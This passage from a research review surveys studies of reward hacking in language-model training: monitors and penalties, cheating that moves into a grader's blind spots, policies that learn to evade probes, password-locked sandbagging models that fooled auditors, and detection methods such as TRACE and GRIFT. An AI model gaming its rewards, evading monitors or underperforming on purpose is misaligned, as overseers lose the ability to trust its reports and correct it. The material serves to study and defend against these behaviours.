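The policy learned to cheat on all three tasks, though nobody had prompted or fine-tuned it to do so. Before training, a biography contained roughly 4 or 5 checkable claims, and the reference text supported 23% of them. After training, a biography contained about 14, and the text supported 11%. The number of unsupported claims rose from 3 or 4 to about 13, though some of these may have been true but missing from the reference text.

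Individual claims became less reliable here, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not find in their medical answers. The biography grader checked the facts throughout, so this was not a blind spot. Detail carried enough extra weight to override the fact check. When all three qualities counted equally, the share of supported claims rose to 49%.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues then added monitors to the coding task and subtracted 3.0 from the reward of any answer a monitor flagged. One monitor was an LLM judge given a description of how the task worked but not of the flaw. The other was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. Most runs still ended in reward hacking with either monitor.

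Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving what the policy learned about coding. They attribute this to random mistakes having no pattern for the policy to learn.

They also compared the expected reward for cheating with that for an honest attempt. When cheating began to spread, the policy solved about 35% of problems honestly. With a 90% accurate monitor, the sums are

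cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. By the same sums, the two break even when the monitor is 82.5% accurate. At 70%, cheating is worth 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65. Randomness alone therefore does not make a monitor effective, because the penalties must also make cheating unprofitable on average.

The 70% monitor is better evidence about patterns than the 90% monitor, which also caught much more of the cheating than the real judge did. Before training, the judge caught 67% of cheating and flagged only 3.5% of other answers. Those rates would make cheating worth 1.48 and an honest attempt 1.45. The judge should have been the better deterrent, but the simulated 70% monitor did at least as well.

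The pattern of a monitor's misses matters a great deal. Suppose a policy can cheat in ten equally common ways, and two monitors each catch 90% of cheating overall. The first catches each way 90% of the time, while the second always catches nine of the ways and never catches the tenth.

| Monitor | Expected reward for the nine ways | Expected reward for the tenth way |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every way 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
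| Always catches nine, never the tenth | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Under the second monitor, the tenth way of cheating gets the same reward as a correct solution. A policy that tries it often enough will soon use little else, even though the two monitors score the same on a test of average accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi note that with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors also lower final performance, and the size of the drop depends strongly on the model.

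A developer can also make a grader less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random fraction of the rubric's criteria at each training step, much like the random reading in the earlier effort example. This makes it harder for a policy to earn reward with a fixed template. Random removal cannot help with a fault that no criterion covers, because the remaining criteria will never cover it either.

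### Why accuracy before training predicted little

Two of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested performed almost equally well before training. Qwen3 235B classified 85.7% of the test examples correctly and GLM 5.1 classified 85.2%, and each caught about 67% of the cheating. But policies trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. Adding reasoning improved one judge and made another worse.

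In the runs Wong and colleagues examined, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43% as policies began to misbehave in ways it did not detect. Accuracy on the same outputs also fell by 30 to 34% for three judges not used in those runs, so the judges shared weaknesses, as Zhou's panel did.

The probe failed in two stages. The policy first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, the policy's internal activity changed so that the probe detected less of the cheating, even though the probe affected training only through a penalty on the score.

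In one run with a very sensitive probe, this change happened without any cheating. The probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all falsely, and the policy learned to avoid setting it off. By the end, the probe's detection rate on a fixed set of old cheating examples had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the outputs would have judged the run a complete success, but if the policy had started cheating later, the probe would have missed about half of it.

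### How strong a penalty should be

A monitor has to affect the reward enough to discourage cheating. Wong and colleagues measured its influence as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Greater influence correlated with less cheating (−0.65). But it also correlated, more weakly, with larger changes in the internal activity that the probe measured (−0.24, where negative values mean more evasion).

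With light penalties, policies cheated openly even though this occasionally lost them reward. The heaviest penalties rose with the monitor's suspicion score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of runs with these penalties, the policy stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that drew little or no penalty.

Making the problems easier avoids this trade-off, because it raises the reward for honesty without putting more pressure on the monitor. When the untrained policy could solve 20% of the problems, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. When it could solve 49%, only 60% of those runs did, and doubling the length of training barely changed the result. The expected-reward calculation also supports this, since if the policy solved 60% of problems honestly instead of 35%, a random monitor would need to be only 70% accurate for honesty to yield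 more expected reward than hacking.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When the monitor was a probe, they left flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. The table compares training with each monitor to training without one.

| Task and monitor | Effect of the first version | Fall in cheating after the changes |
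|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | None | 22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | 86.2 points |

The best evidence for repair comes from the medical task, where both improved monitors brought cheating down to the rate of a policy trained without the flaw, with little or no loss of accuracy. The judge nearly eliminated cheating on the biographies as well, but the reference text still supported only 32% of the claims, compared with 49% when the reward had no flaw. The measured rates cover only the flaw that Wong and colleagues built in, so they could miss a shift to some other fault.

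### Leaving flagged answers out of training

Screening removes flagged answers from the training update without penalizing them, so it puts less pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. In the coding task, screening with a probe prevented the change in internal activity, but cheating still spread through mistakes the probe had made from the start. With judges, screening brought no benefit.

In a smaller benchmark on the coding task in December 2025, the same researchers found that penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did. At the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding ability.

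Even perfect screening failed in four of the ten newer runs. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests *and* its program was wrong. Screening removed all of these answers but kept correct programs that also replaced the tests, along with failed attempts to replace them. The correct programs earned full reward, so training made the policy more likely to replace tests. A penalty would have trained the policy against cheating, whereas screening only withheld the reward for it.

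### A penalty that moved the cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of displacement. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle with three known ways to cheat, using a monitor that always caught one of them and never caught the other two. At the start, the policy cheated in the detectable way on 2.0% of puzzles and in other ways on about 2.7%.

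After training with a penalty, the detectable cheating had disappeared, but the policy cheated in one of the undetectable ways on about 26% of puzzles. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. This is relocation as defined earlier. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer cheated.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors on which penalties fail in this way, so their experiment shows that displacement can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

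The quality of the monitor can determine whether training produces honesty or evasion. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, compared lie detectors that caught about 70% and about 90% of lies. With the weaker detector and a weak KL penalty, about 90% of the policy's answers were lies that the detector missed. A stronger KL penalty brought deception close to zero. With the better detector, the KL penalty mattered much less, because training had few undetected lies to reinforce.

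### Confining what the policy learns from cheating

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide where in the model learning takes place:

1. Before training, the developer freezes the original model and adds two small groups of new neurons to each layer.
2. Answers that the monitor does not flag update both groups. Flagged answers update only the second group, at double strength.
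3. After training, the developer deletes the second group.

The monitor never changes the reward, so a policy gains nothing by evading it. Most versions also include some training with the first group alone, on tasks where cheating is impossible or penalised, so that the model still works after the deletion.

On the arithmetic puzzle, the policy learned to cheat in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second group, it cheated in any of the three ways on only 1.6% of attempts, below the starting rate of 4.7%. Its solve rate was also roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

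The undetectable kinds of cheating never spread in these runs. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so a new way to cheat has little advantage when the policy already earns full reward from an old one. Penalizing the old way removes it, which gives the new one an advantage.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. Ward and colleagues also trained a very small model (135 million parameters) on six toy tasks. One task asked simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and gave a bonus for each of four emphatic words, of which the monitor recognised only three. Under a penalty, the policy settled on the word the monitor didn't recognise. Across the six tasks, penalties and screening both left high rates of undetected cheating.

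GRAFT reduced both kinds of cheating, even on tasks where undetected cheating continued throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the second group may absorb a general tendency to cheat, but describe their evidence as weak.

GRAFT also depends on which kind of cheating the monitor catches. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable forms, GRAFT still worked on two of the tasks, but on a third the policy cheated about 60% of the time. Deleting the second group of neurons won't help if what they learn from detected cheating doesn't resemble the undetected kind. GRAFT can also fail to teach the task. A policy that cheats on every attempt produces no honest answers to reinforce, and some useful skill may end up in the neurons that the developer deletes.

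Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recorded coding sessions instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When they told the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, whereas a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without the instruction, cheating rates were below 5% for most methods, so the test did not clearly separate them. These results come from one training run per method.

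Another method that leaves the reward alone needs no monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, and leaves its answers free to change. The penalty is meant to preserve how the model represents the task, on the assumption that cheating begins with a change in that representation. On three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

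### Favouring regions where the reward is accurate

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that many grading errors appear as sudden jumps in the reward between similar answers. Suppose a grader gives a 2 and a 9 to two answers that mean nearly the same thing. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, at least one of these scores must be badly wrong.

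Their method steers training away from such jumps by maximising

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)².

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradient is small, slight changes to the parameters barely affect the average reward. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this penalty does not keep the policy close to its starting point.

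The largest gains came on school mathematics graded by an LLM judge that could see the right answer. The table gives true accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With no penalty, the larger policy learned to satisfy the judge and almost stopped solving problems. The gradient penalty also helped with a reward model trained on preferences. A policy with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the gradient penalty, and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate.

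The theory assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. This is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but incorrect, although they did not see this happen.

Blind spots that come from not checking are flat in this way. If a grader never opens cited documents, replacing a true citation with a false one leaves the score unchanged, so there is no jump for the method to avoid. The method should therefore help when a grader reads an answer and misjudges it, but not when the error is in something the grader never checks.

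### The weakest check and the average check

Ward and colleagues' monitor caught all of one kind of cheating and none of the others, so the policy could still cheat in the other ways. The improved judges in Wong and colleagues' study were given only a general description of reward hacking, and a more capable judge with a lower threshold probably catches more of every kind. This difference could explain why the policy switched to other kinds of cheating in the first study, while cheating fell in the second. If so, a grader's average accuracy matters less than the kind of error it catches least often, among the kinds the policy can produce.

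Which kinds of cheating a policy can produce depends partly on its size, so experiments on small models can't settle the question. Before the puzzle experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on examples that made it try all three kinds of cheating more consistently. A larger model might not need this help, and it might also work out which checks are weak. Both would make it more likely that a better grader moves the gap instead of removing it. But a larger model also solves more problems honestly, which, according to the expected-reward calculations, makes even a mediocre monitor more effective. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Ward and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same monitor, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

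The monitors were also simpler than the graders of long reports. Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used fixed rules with deliberate gaps, and Wong and colleagues used monitors that gave a single verdict on a short answer. In a long report, adding a citation check closes one blind spot but leaves others, such as quotations or dates. Errors there would need some advantage over correct work to become more common.

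## How such adaptation could be detected

A developer who adds a citation check needs to know whether errors in quotations or dates have since increased. The grader's scores cannot show this, because the record of a training run looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, as Moya and colleagues proved. The developer has to audit the outputs, vary what the grader checks and see how the errors change, or examine the model's internals.

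### Auditing the outputs

Zhou's answer key was a hidden check, and it could expose his judge's errors because it played no part in the reward. Such a check becomes less reliable when developers use it to select models. If a developer runs it on fifty checkpoints and releases the one with the best score, the selection slightly favors faults that the check misses.

A single error total is weak evidence of whether errors have moved. The auditor has to record the location and type of each error, then divide each count by the number of places where that error could have occurred. Suppose answers grow from 4 citations to 10, and 5% of the citations are wrong both times. The average answer now contains 0.5 wrong citations instead of 0.2, even though the error rate hasn't changed. The rate is better evidence of whether errors have moved, but the count matters more to someone who acts on the answer.

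These counts cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to count. To find others, an auditor can check everything in a random sample of outputs, with the sources open and no time limit. If the auditor draws the sample from ordinary use after the policy has written its answers, nothing in a prompt can reveal which answers will be audited. So a policy that behaves well only on tests it can recognise will behave no better on the audited answers than on the rest.

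If 1% of outputs contain a certain fault, 300 random audits have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output, because the chance of including none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A fault present in one output in 10,000 would require about 30,000 audits for the same chance, so random auditing is a poor way to find rare but dangerous content.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the fault on seeing it.

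| Share of faulty outputs the auditor recognises | Chance that 300 audits catch at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in ten | 26% | 2,995 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

An auditor that overlooks the same things as the grader will miss the same faults, which is a real risk when the auditor is another language model, because judges share many of their mistakes. Liu and colleagues discovered that their reference judge was giving high scores to refusals only by reading the outputs. A useful auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the text the grader saw, such as the cited documents or the results of running the program.

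Developers can estimate an auditor's detection rate by planting known errors in some outputs. The auditor will probably catch a smaller share of the policy's own errors, because training may have favoured errors that are hard to notice.

### A rise, not just a wider gap

In the earlier example, 1,000 passages contained 50 wrong figures and 50 wrong citations before training. The grader checked only the figures, and wrong figures fell to 20. The table compares three ways of summarising what an audit might then find.

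| Measure | Before training | Uneven improvement | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations minus wrong figures | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of all errors that are in citations | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Wrong citations per 1,000 passages | 50 | 50 | 80 |

Only the last row separates the two outcomes.

A rise from 50 to 80 could still be chance. If each passage contains at most one wrong citation, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

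√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011.

The rise of 0.03 is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred comparisons. With only 300 passages each time, the same rise would be 1.5 standard errors, so 300 audits are enough to find a fairly common fault but too few to show that it has grown by this much. Even with 1,000 passages, a true rise of this size would come out below two standard errors about one time in five because of sampling noise. Using the same prompts before and after training removes some of the noise.

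Searching many kinds of error can produce false alarms. Among twenty kinds that have not changed, on average one will cross the two-standard-error threshold by chance. Auditors can choose in advance which kinds to test, or confirm any rise on a fresh sample.

Concealment can even make an increase in errors look like a decrease. The hypothetical reader with ten minutes caught 40 of the 50 wrong citations before training and 24 of the 80 afterwards. An audit by this reader would show wrong citations falling from 40 to 24, when they had risen from 50 to 80. To correct for this, someone has to check part of the sample more thoroughly before and after training to estimate the reader's detection rates. Dividing 40 by a rate of 0.8 and 24 by a rate of 0.3 gives the true totals of 50 and 80.

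### Moving the blind spot

A rise in wrong citations could have a cause other than the blind spot. For example, training may have made the passages more detailed, and detailed claims may be harder to cite correctly. The most direct test is to create the blind spot deliberately. Researchers would train three copies of the same policy, each against a different grader: one that checks everything, one that skips citations, and one that skips figures. A hidden check would then count the errors in all three copies.

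These invented results show wrong figures and wrong citations per 1,000 passages, starting from 50 of each.

| Grader used in training | Under uneven improvement | Under relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks both | 20 figures, 20 citations | 20 figures, 20 citations |
| Skips citations | 20 figures, 50 citations | 20 figures, 80 citations |
| Skips figures | 50 figures, 20 citations | 80 figures, 20 citations |

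In both columns, errors are concentrated in whatever the grader doesn't check, and they move when the blind spot moves. The copy trained against the full grader therefore can't show on its own that training moved errors into the blind spot. It shows how far errors there could have fallen, but only a comparison with the starting policy shows whether they rose. Moving the blind spot rules out the possibility that training harms citations regardless of what the grader checks.

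The test can also help decide between the three views if researchers separate what the grader does from what the policy has been told. In one run, they could switch the grader partway through training without telling the policy. In another, they could train the policy on documents stating that the grader now skips figures, much as Højmark and colleagues did to measure the grader gap, while the grader still skips citations.

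| Change | Optimisation alone | Broad habits | Working out what the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader skips all citations | Errors rise gradually, if careless citations are already common and save effort | Errors rise and carry over to similar material in new tasks | Errors may rise early, and stay within what the grader skips |
| Grader skips arbitrary passages | Errors rise on the training prompts | Little or no rise on new prompts | No rise on new prompts unless the model can find out which passages |
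| Grader switches, policy not told | Errors follow as rewards accumulate | Errors follow slowly, and the old habit lingers | Errors follow once the model notices |
| Policy told of a switch, grader unchanged | No change | No change | Errors move before any new reward |

The last row is the clearest, because only a policy that uses information about its grader would respond to the announcement. Optimisation and broad habits are much harder to tell apart, since they differ mainly in how far the errors spread beyond the training prompts. A policy may also do more than one of these.

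Parts of this design already exist. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks and trained controls without them. CHERRL planted biases in a judge. But these flaws affected the verdict on a whole answer, so the experiments could not show errors moving from one part of an answer to another.

### How much reasoning an answer needed

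An outside auditor with one finished model can't retrain it three times, but may be able to examine how it reaches its answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE, a method for cases where a model exploits a loophole but writes reasoning that looks honest. In one setting, the prompt for each mathematics problem included the correct answer, disguised as the problem's identification number. Policies learned to copy it while writing out a plausible solution. To label which answers were copied, the researchers put a wrong number in the prompt and checked whether the policy failed.

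TRACE relies on the idea that using a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. It has three steps:

1. Cut the model's written reasoning short at several points and force an answer at each one.
2. Calculate the average reward for those early answers.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning the model had used, and take the area under the curve.

If the early answers earn nothing until 80% of the way through and full reward afterwards, the area is 0.2. If they earn full reward from 10% onwards, the area is 0.9, and most of the written reasoning was unnecessary. TRACE flags an answer if its area exceeds the policy's average before training.

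On mathematics with the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, the maximum, for a 3-billion-parameter policy. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a smaller text monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole without a prior description of it. The researchers grouped answers by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the groups, and the model identified the numbers in the prompts as the loophole.

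TRACE works by cutting a policy's reasoning short, so the policy has to write some. One small coding policy stopped writing any reasoning, which left both TRACE and the text monitor with nothing to examine. TRACE has similar trouble when a policy can guess a multiple-choice answer without reasoning. It also gives higher scores to honest policies that write too much about easy problems. If the policy was already cheating before training, the threshold will be too high.

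TRACE could rank policies backwards when the evaluator skips the citation check. Suppose the reward depends only on the figures. A careful policy finishes the figures halfway through its reasoning and uses the other half to check the citations, so early answers earn full reward from the halfway point and the area is 0.5. A policy that ignores the citations finishes the figures at the very end, so its area is close to zero. The careful policy would therefore score as more suspicious, because TRACE measures the effort needed to earn the reward rather than to do the whole job.

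### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method for detecting the same kind of cheating without relying on how early the reward arrives. For each answer, GRIFT calculates how the parameters of small components added to the model would have to change to make that answer more likely. It uses the components in the five layers that transform the model's internal state the most, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint.

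GRIFT sorts the fingerprints into two groups. An inspector reads the 16 answers closest to the centre of each group and decides which group is the cheating one. In the experiments, the inspectors were strong language models that weren't told what the loophole was. GRIFT then scores every other answer by its distance from the two centres.

GRIFT had an F1 of around 80% on both code and logic questions, compared with about 60% for TRACE. The text monitor scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. On mathematics, GRIFT detected cheating from the earliest checkpoints, while TRACE reached at most 53% and the monitor 43%. The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, since the other two methods had no inspected examples to learn from. For the logic questions, the labels also came from another language model, GPT-5.

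GRIFT did worse when more than 90% of answers involved cheating, because the sorting method tends to form groups of similar size. This seriously limits its use for finding blind spots. If a policy has stopped checking its citations in almost every answer, it may produce too few careful answers to form a second group, and the two groups might then reflect some other difference, such as subject. An inspector who doesn't open the cited documents might also mislabel a group of careless answers.

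Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before cheating became dominant, sampled answers that earned full reward, discarded those GRIFT marked as suspicious and trained the policy to imitate the rest. The table gives accuracy by a stricter test for mathematics and code, and ordinary test accuracy for logic.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
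|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint where they stopped | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Then imitation of randomly chosen answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Then imitation of answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Then imitation of answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

On mathematics, stopping early helped much more than the filter did. GRIFT still gave the best result on all three tasks, and on code it was the only filter that improved on the checkpoint.

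The filter ran after reinforcement learning had stopped, so the policy had little chance to adapt to it. Using a detector throughout training is riskier, because optimising against a monitor changes the behaviour it has to detect (*hacktrace*, 2026). A false-alarm rate measured beforehand, such as the 5% that set the probe's threshold in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, may therefore not hold once training begins.

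### Reading internal activity

Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to break the copies' internal activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two copies apart. The classifier estimates at every word fragment how likely it is that the model is reward hacking.

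They then tested it on held-out models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. With 5% to 90% hacking examples in the mixture, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers. The signal was strongest early in the Llama model's reasoning and late in the Qwen model's.

Such a classifier may detect the training data rather than the cheating. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), using models they had fine-tuned to fail mathematics questions when the prompt mentioned an audit. Their first probe, trained to distinguish such a model from the original, did so perfectly, but it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

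A probe trained against a harmless twin, a model trained on the same prompts but with correct answers, again worked perfectly within one training run but did poorly on new runs. Soopal and colleagues had decided in advance that a useful probe should have few false alarms and separate the two kinds of model well in at least four of five held-out runs. The probe did so in one run, or in two when its training included more kinds of harmless model. In one of the five runs the model had not learned to underperform, so success in all five may have been impossible, but the probe could still have succeeded in four.

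Reinforcement learning changes much about a policy besides how it treats the evaluator's blind spots, so that effect is hard to isolate by comparing the policy's activity before and after training. A copy trained against a grader without those blind spots would be a good control because its training would otherwise be nearly the same. Both types of training would need several runs.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, offers some hope of locating adaptation within an answer. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage. After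 it had been trained to hide its behavior, automated questioning almost never got it to admit what it was doing.

One internal feature, however, was active on the words where the model exploited a bias and on the documents that described the biases. An auditor could use such a feature to mark suspicious passages for checking. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether auditors who knew nothing about the biases would have noticed it. The failed probe in Wen and colleagues' study also suggests that a feature that works on a model with a deliberately trained objective may be absent from one that adapted through ordinary rewards.

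### An auditing game

Sandbagging research deals with a related problem, in which a model can do something but doesn't when someone is measuring. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test of the available methods, run by the UK AI Security Institute.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits intended to raise suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

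In the first phase, the blue team was right about one of the five models. It was over 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging. It also wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. An automated reader also treated an honest model's garbled arithmetic as deliberate.

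The probes had given consistently high scores for Cedar. But double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team trained the models on a single correct demonstration of each test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But its confidence that Oak, the other sandbagger, was cheating fell from 93% to 49%, because the team ran out of time to train Oak on the one test where Oak underperformed. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly.

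Later analysis showed that a demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Honest models also improved with training. One gained 10 points on a science test, and most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always made the same moves. Training was therefore a more reliable way to remove the sandbagging than to detect it.

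The game included only two sandbaggers, both built from the same Llama model, so it can't give reliable error rates. The red team had also trained them directly to underperform. A model that had to decide for itself when to fail might reveal more in its written reasoning, or might resist training better.

### Other ways to find withheld ability

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's parameters to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it may disrupt whatever is holding back a sandbagging model, so an improvement would be suspicious. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, the best score with noise averaged 1.094 times the normal score when a model was sandbagging and 1.038 times when it wasn't. The difference was too small and too variable to establish that a particular model was sandbagging. Models that had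 only been instructed to underperform roughly doubled their scores with noise.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared a model's internal state when it was answering honestly with its state when it was holding back, and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the state to its honest value along that direction, in a single layer. This restored most of the missing ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Timing mattered, because a later layer could reinstate the intention to hold back if they intervened too early, and the model had already settled on an answer if they intervened too late.

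The edit failed on models whose training had scrambled the internal state across many layers. It also requires known examples of the same model answering honestly and holding back, which an auditor investigating an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have.

Simpler tests have had mixed results. A model that knows the answers and avoids them should score below chance on multiple-choice questions, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that this test missed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters instructed to fail. One Llama model chose option E 21 percentage points more often instead of avoiding the right answers. Counting how often it chose each option would have exposed this.

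Asking the model directly is unreliable even when the model is honest. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confirmed 3 of 11 statements about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B confirmed 6. Three other ordinary models made no such mistakes.

A detector may stop working after the model is retrained. Soopal and colleagues' detector compared the text of answers given with and without a mention of an audit. At first it separated the two almost perfectly (0.978, where 0.5 is chance). After they twice revised the training data and retrained the model, it scored 0.560, although mentioning an audit still cut the model's accuracy by 40 points. Eight of their other models failed on purpose under one prompt but not under the prompt used to test the detectors, so those tests could not show whether the detectors would catch deliberate failure.

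### Which methods transfer to blind spots

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, from over-optimising a reward, which makes a policy score better than it should. An auditor looking for sandbagging has to compare a low score with the policy's actual ability, which may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes. A false citation is much easier to establish, because anyone can check the cited document without knowing whether the policy could have done better.

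| Method from sandbagging research | What it relies on | Use for faults the grader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for odd mistakes | Mistakes that look deliberate | Limited, since accepted errors tend to look ordinary |
| Adding noise to the parameters | Something that suppresses an ability | Little, unless the policy is actively holding back |
| Setting the internal state to its honest value | Known examples of honest and dishonest conduct | Possible if the policy is careful only when it expects a check |
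| Training on a correct demonstration | An ability that the policy has but doesn't use | Shows whether the policy could do better, but not why it doesn't |
| Changing what the model believes | Conduct that depends on expected consequences | Good for detecting conditional conduct |
| Probes with matched controls | A stable internal difference | Possible, but they may fail on new training runs |

*Propensities Please* changes a model's beliefs by giving it harmless data-analysis questions and stating that models that score too high will have some of their capabilities removed. A model that deliberately does worse has shown that it is willing to sandbag, even if nobody knows its full ability. A similar test for blind spots would vary what the policy believes about which parts the grader reads. This test would miss a policy that has simply become careless with citations, because it should be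 equally careless under either belief.

Once an audit has found such carelessness, training on demonstrations could help explain it. Suppose wrong citations have risen from 50 to 80 per 1,000 passages, and a few correct demonstrations bring them down to 30. The policy evidently still knew how to cite. The starting policy should receive the same demonstrations, because honest models also improved in the auditing game. If it also reaches 30, training against the incomplete grader made the policy less careful but not less skilled. Similarly, Yue and Vance found that their policies could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. If the trained policy stays near 80 while the starting policy reaches 30, the likelier explanation is that training against the incomplete grader damaged the skill.
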